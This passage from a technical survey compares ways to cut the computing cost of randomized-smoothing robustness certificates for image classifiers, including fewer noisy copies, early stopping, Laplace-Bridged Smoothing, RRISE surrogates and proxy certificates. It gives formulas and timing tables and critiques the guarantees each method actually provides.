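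Projected smoothing, which keeps only an image's principal components, takes extra time to measure the cylindrical certified region. Pfrommer and colleagues needed about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 19 seconds per SVHN image to bound the region's volume, about as long as the sampling took. The calculation searches for the point on the cylinder's axis whose largest pixel value is as small as possible, with one variable for each discarded dimension. It did not fit in memory for ImageNet, where a full list of the discarded directions would fill about 90 gigabytes and their machine had about 60.

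Using the certificate requires none of this. To check whether the region covers a particular perturbation, the program projects the perturbation and compares the projection's length with the radius. For fixed groups of pixels, even the volume bound needs no search, because the answer is the group mean furthest from mid-grey.

### Fewer copies, smaller radius

The easiest way to save time is to use fewer copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, work out what this does to the radius. With n copies, the lower bound on a vote share p_A is on average about

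p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n),

where z is 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.1%. They put this bound into the radius formula, replace Φ⁻¹ with a simpler approximation and average over images, assuming that nearly all of them have a vote share of at least 0.7. The result is

average radius with n copies ≈ (1 − 1.64z/√n) × average radius with unlimited copies.

This gives 83% of the full radius for 1,000 copies and 98% for 100,000. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many copies.

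Seferis and colleagues also apply the ratio to single images, where it is only a rough guide. If we repeat the calculation for one image, the constant 1.64 becomes 2.5 at p_A = 0.7, 1.3 at 0.9 and 3.0 at 0.999, so images with close or nearly unanimous votes lose more than the average.

For an observed vote share of 0.9 at σ = 0.5, the usual certification procedure gives these radii, with times for ImageNet at 1.1 milliseconds per copy:

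| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A | Radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 110 s |
| unlimited | 0.900 | 0.64 | |

Using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 makes certification a hundred times faster and shrinks this radius by 12%. The largest radius that can be certified, which requires a unanimous vote, shrinks by 36%, from 1.91 to 1.23.

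Seferis and colleagues tested the relation on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They paired noisy copies of an image with harmful requests and had a second model judge whether each answer was harmful. With 100 copies, the average radius was about half the radius with 10,000. On four graphics cards, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and about 38 seconds with 1,000. With up to about 50 copies, certification took hardly longer than generating a single answer, because the cards process many copies at once.

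If averaging raised the vote share from 0.90 to 0.95, 1,000 copies would certify a radius of 0.72, which is larger than unlimited copies could certify at 0.90. Using computing time for a good cleaning step can therefore increase the radius more than using it for extra votes. DRS can also avoid most of the doubling in its computing time by using 50,000 copies for each half instead of 100,000. It would then need no more passes than ordinary smoothing, and at vote shares of 0.9 the radius would shrink by only about 0.5%.

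A program can also stop sampling once the vote count shows whether an image reaches a chosen radius, using the confidence sequences from *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. Lin and colleagues timed this method at 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy as ordinary smoothing. In tests by Park and colleagues, a stopping rule inspired by the same work saved less, using 7,281 of 10,000 copies on average on CIFAR-10. The guarantee still holds for each input. The method needs only the votes, so it works with PPRS and, for each half's vote, with DRS.

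### Replacing the noisy copies

Three methods from 2026 go further and replace most or all of the noisy passes.

#### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

The method of Lin and colleagues samples label probabilities from a linear approximation of the network's response to noise. Building the approximation requires computing how the network's internal features change with each pixel value, but then drawing 100,000 samples takes much less computing time than running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of the image.

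Certification time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. The gain was largest on small devices, which cannot process many copies at once. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9, which is 494 times faster. Computing the pixel responses probably takes most of the 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, but the paper's formula for the running time leaves this step out.

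The paper proves that one of its approximations is close when the network's scores vary little, but the certificate ignores the total error, which the paper's own results suggest is very large. With a network trained without noise and σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing gave a correct, certified label for 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while the new method reported 85.4%. Both figures are meant to describe the smoothed classifier, which ordinary smoothing measures directly by sampling, so most of the new certificates cannot be about that classifier. The new method provides no guarantee for individual inputs or on average.

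Adding a fixed grid would be simple, because averaging is linear and fits the approximation exactly. Super-pixels would not fit it, because their groups change abruptly as the noise changes. The radius would remain an estimate in either case.

#### RRISE

Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image:

1. Run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and store the vote shares.
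2. Train a copy of the base classifier to predict these shares in a single pass.
3. On separate images, measure how far the surrogate overstates the winning share, and choose a safety margin that covers most of these errors.
4. For each new image, run the surrogate once, subtract the margin from its predicted share, and apply the usual radius formula.

One pass thus replaces 10,000. On CIFAR-10, 70.3% of images had a correct label and a positive radius, compared with 70.9% for ordinary sampling. The time saved makes up for the preparation time after about 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. These figures match the number of training images in each dataset, as we would expect when processing each training image takes as long as computing one ordinary certificate.

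The guarantee holds only on average over test images. In the main experiments, up to 25% of images may get a radius that is too large. Ordinary smoothing can use a failure probability of 0.1% for each image separately, although Park and colleagues set it to 25% as well in this comparison. They also tested stricter limits, down to 1%.

A more basic problem is that the system outputs the surrogate's label, while the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The surrogate and the smoothed classifier agree on most clean images with a positive radius, but an attacker who alters such an image may change the surrogate's label without changing the smoothed classifier's. The safety margin does not protect against this, because it relies on new images resembling the calibration images, and an attacker can choose images that don't.

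RRISE would suit PPRS well in terms of computing time, because the program would segment noisy copies only while preparing the training and calibration data. For DRS, RRISE would need a surrogate for each half, and the two failure probabilities would add up. Both methods would still have the problem with altered images.

#### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the calculation of a radius with a yes-or-no test at a radius r chosen in advance. The operator first runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The program then sets a threshold on the network's score so that noisy copies of the images that failed rarely pass. For a new image, the program chooses the label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies, and approves that label if its score on one more noisy copy exceeds the threshold.

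The test replaces 1,950 passes with one. Including the 50 passes for the label vote, the total falls from 2,000 to 51, a 39-fold speed-up. On ImageNet at r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the one-pass test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full certificate. Running the full certificate on every image that the one-pass test rejected raised the approval rate to 72%, but this was only 2.4 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

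This guarantee is also an average. At most 5% of future inputs will pass the test with a label that an attacker has changed, though the rate can be higher for particular classes. Unlike RRISE's guarantee, this one covers altered images, as long as the originals resemble the calibration images and the alteration is no larger than r.

To cover altered images, the program applies the half-space bound to the error rate itself. Noisy copies of the calibration images may pass wrongly at a rate of only

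Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and 0.4% for r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, the test approved only 29% of images, compared with 55% for the full certificate. For r = 0.75 the rate is 0.08%, and the method would need about 1,200 calibration images to establish a rate that low even if no copy passed wrongly. The paper therefore reports no result for its standard ResNet at that radius. A calibration that used more computation, with up to 20,000 noisy copies per image, did reach r = 0.75 with a different network. The method therefore saves the most computing time at small radii, while partitioning is meant to help at large ones.

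The method accepts any valid certificate for the calibration images, so it could use PPRS with either a fixed grid or fresh super-pixels. It would then need 51 segmentations per image instead of 2,000. DRS would also qualify if it kept the two halves separate. The version that rejoins them for denoising would first need its radii divided by √2, because the threshold is reliable only if the certificates are valid.
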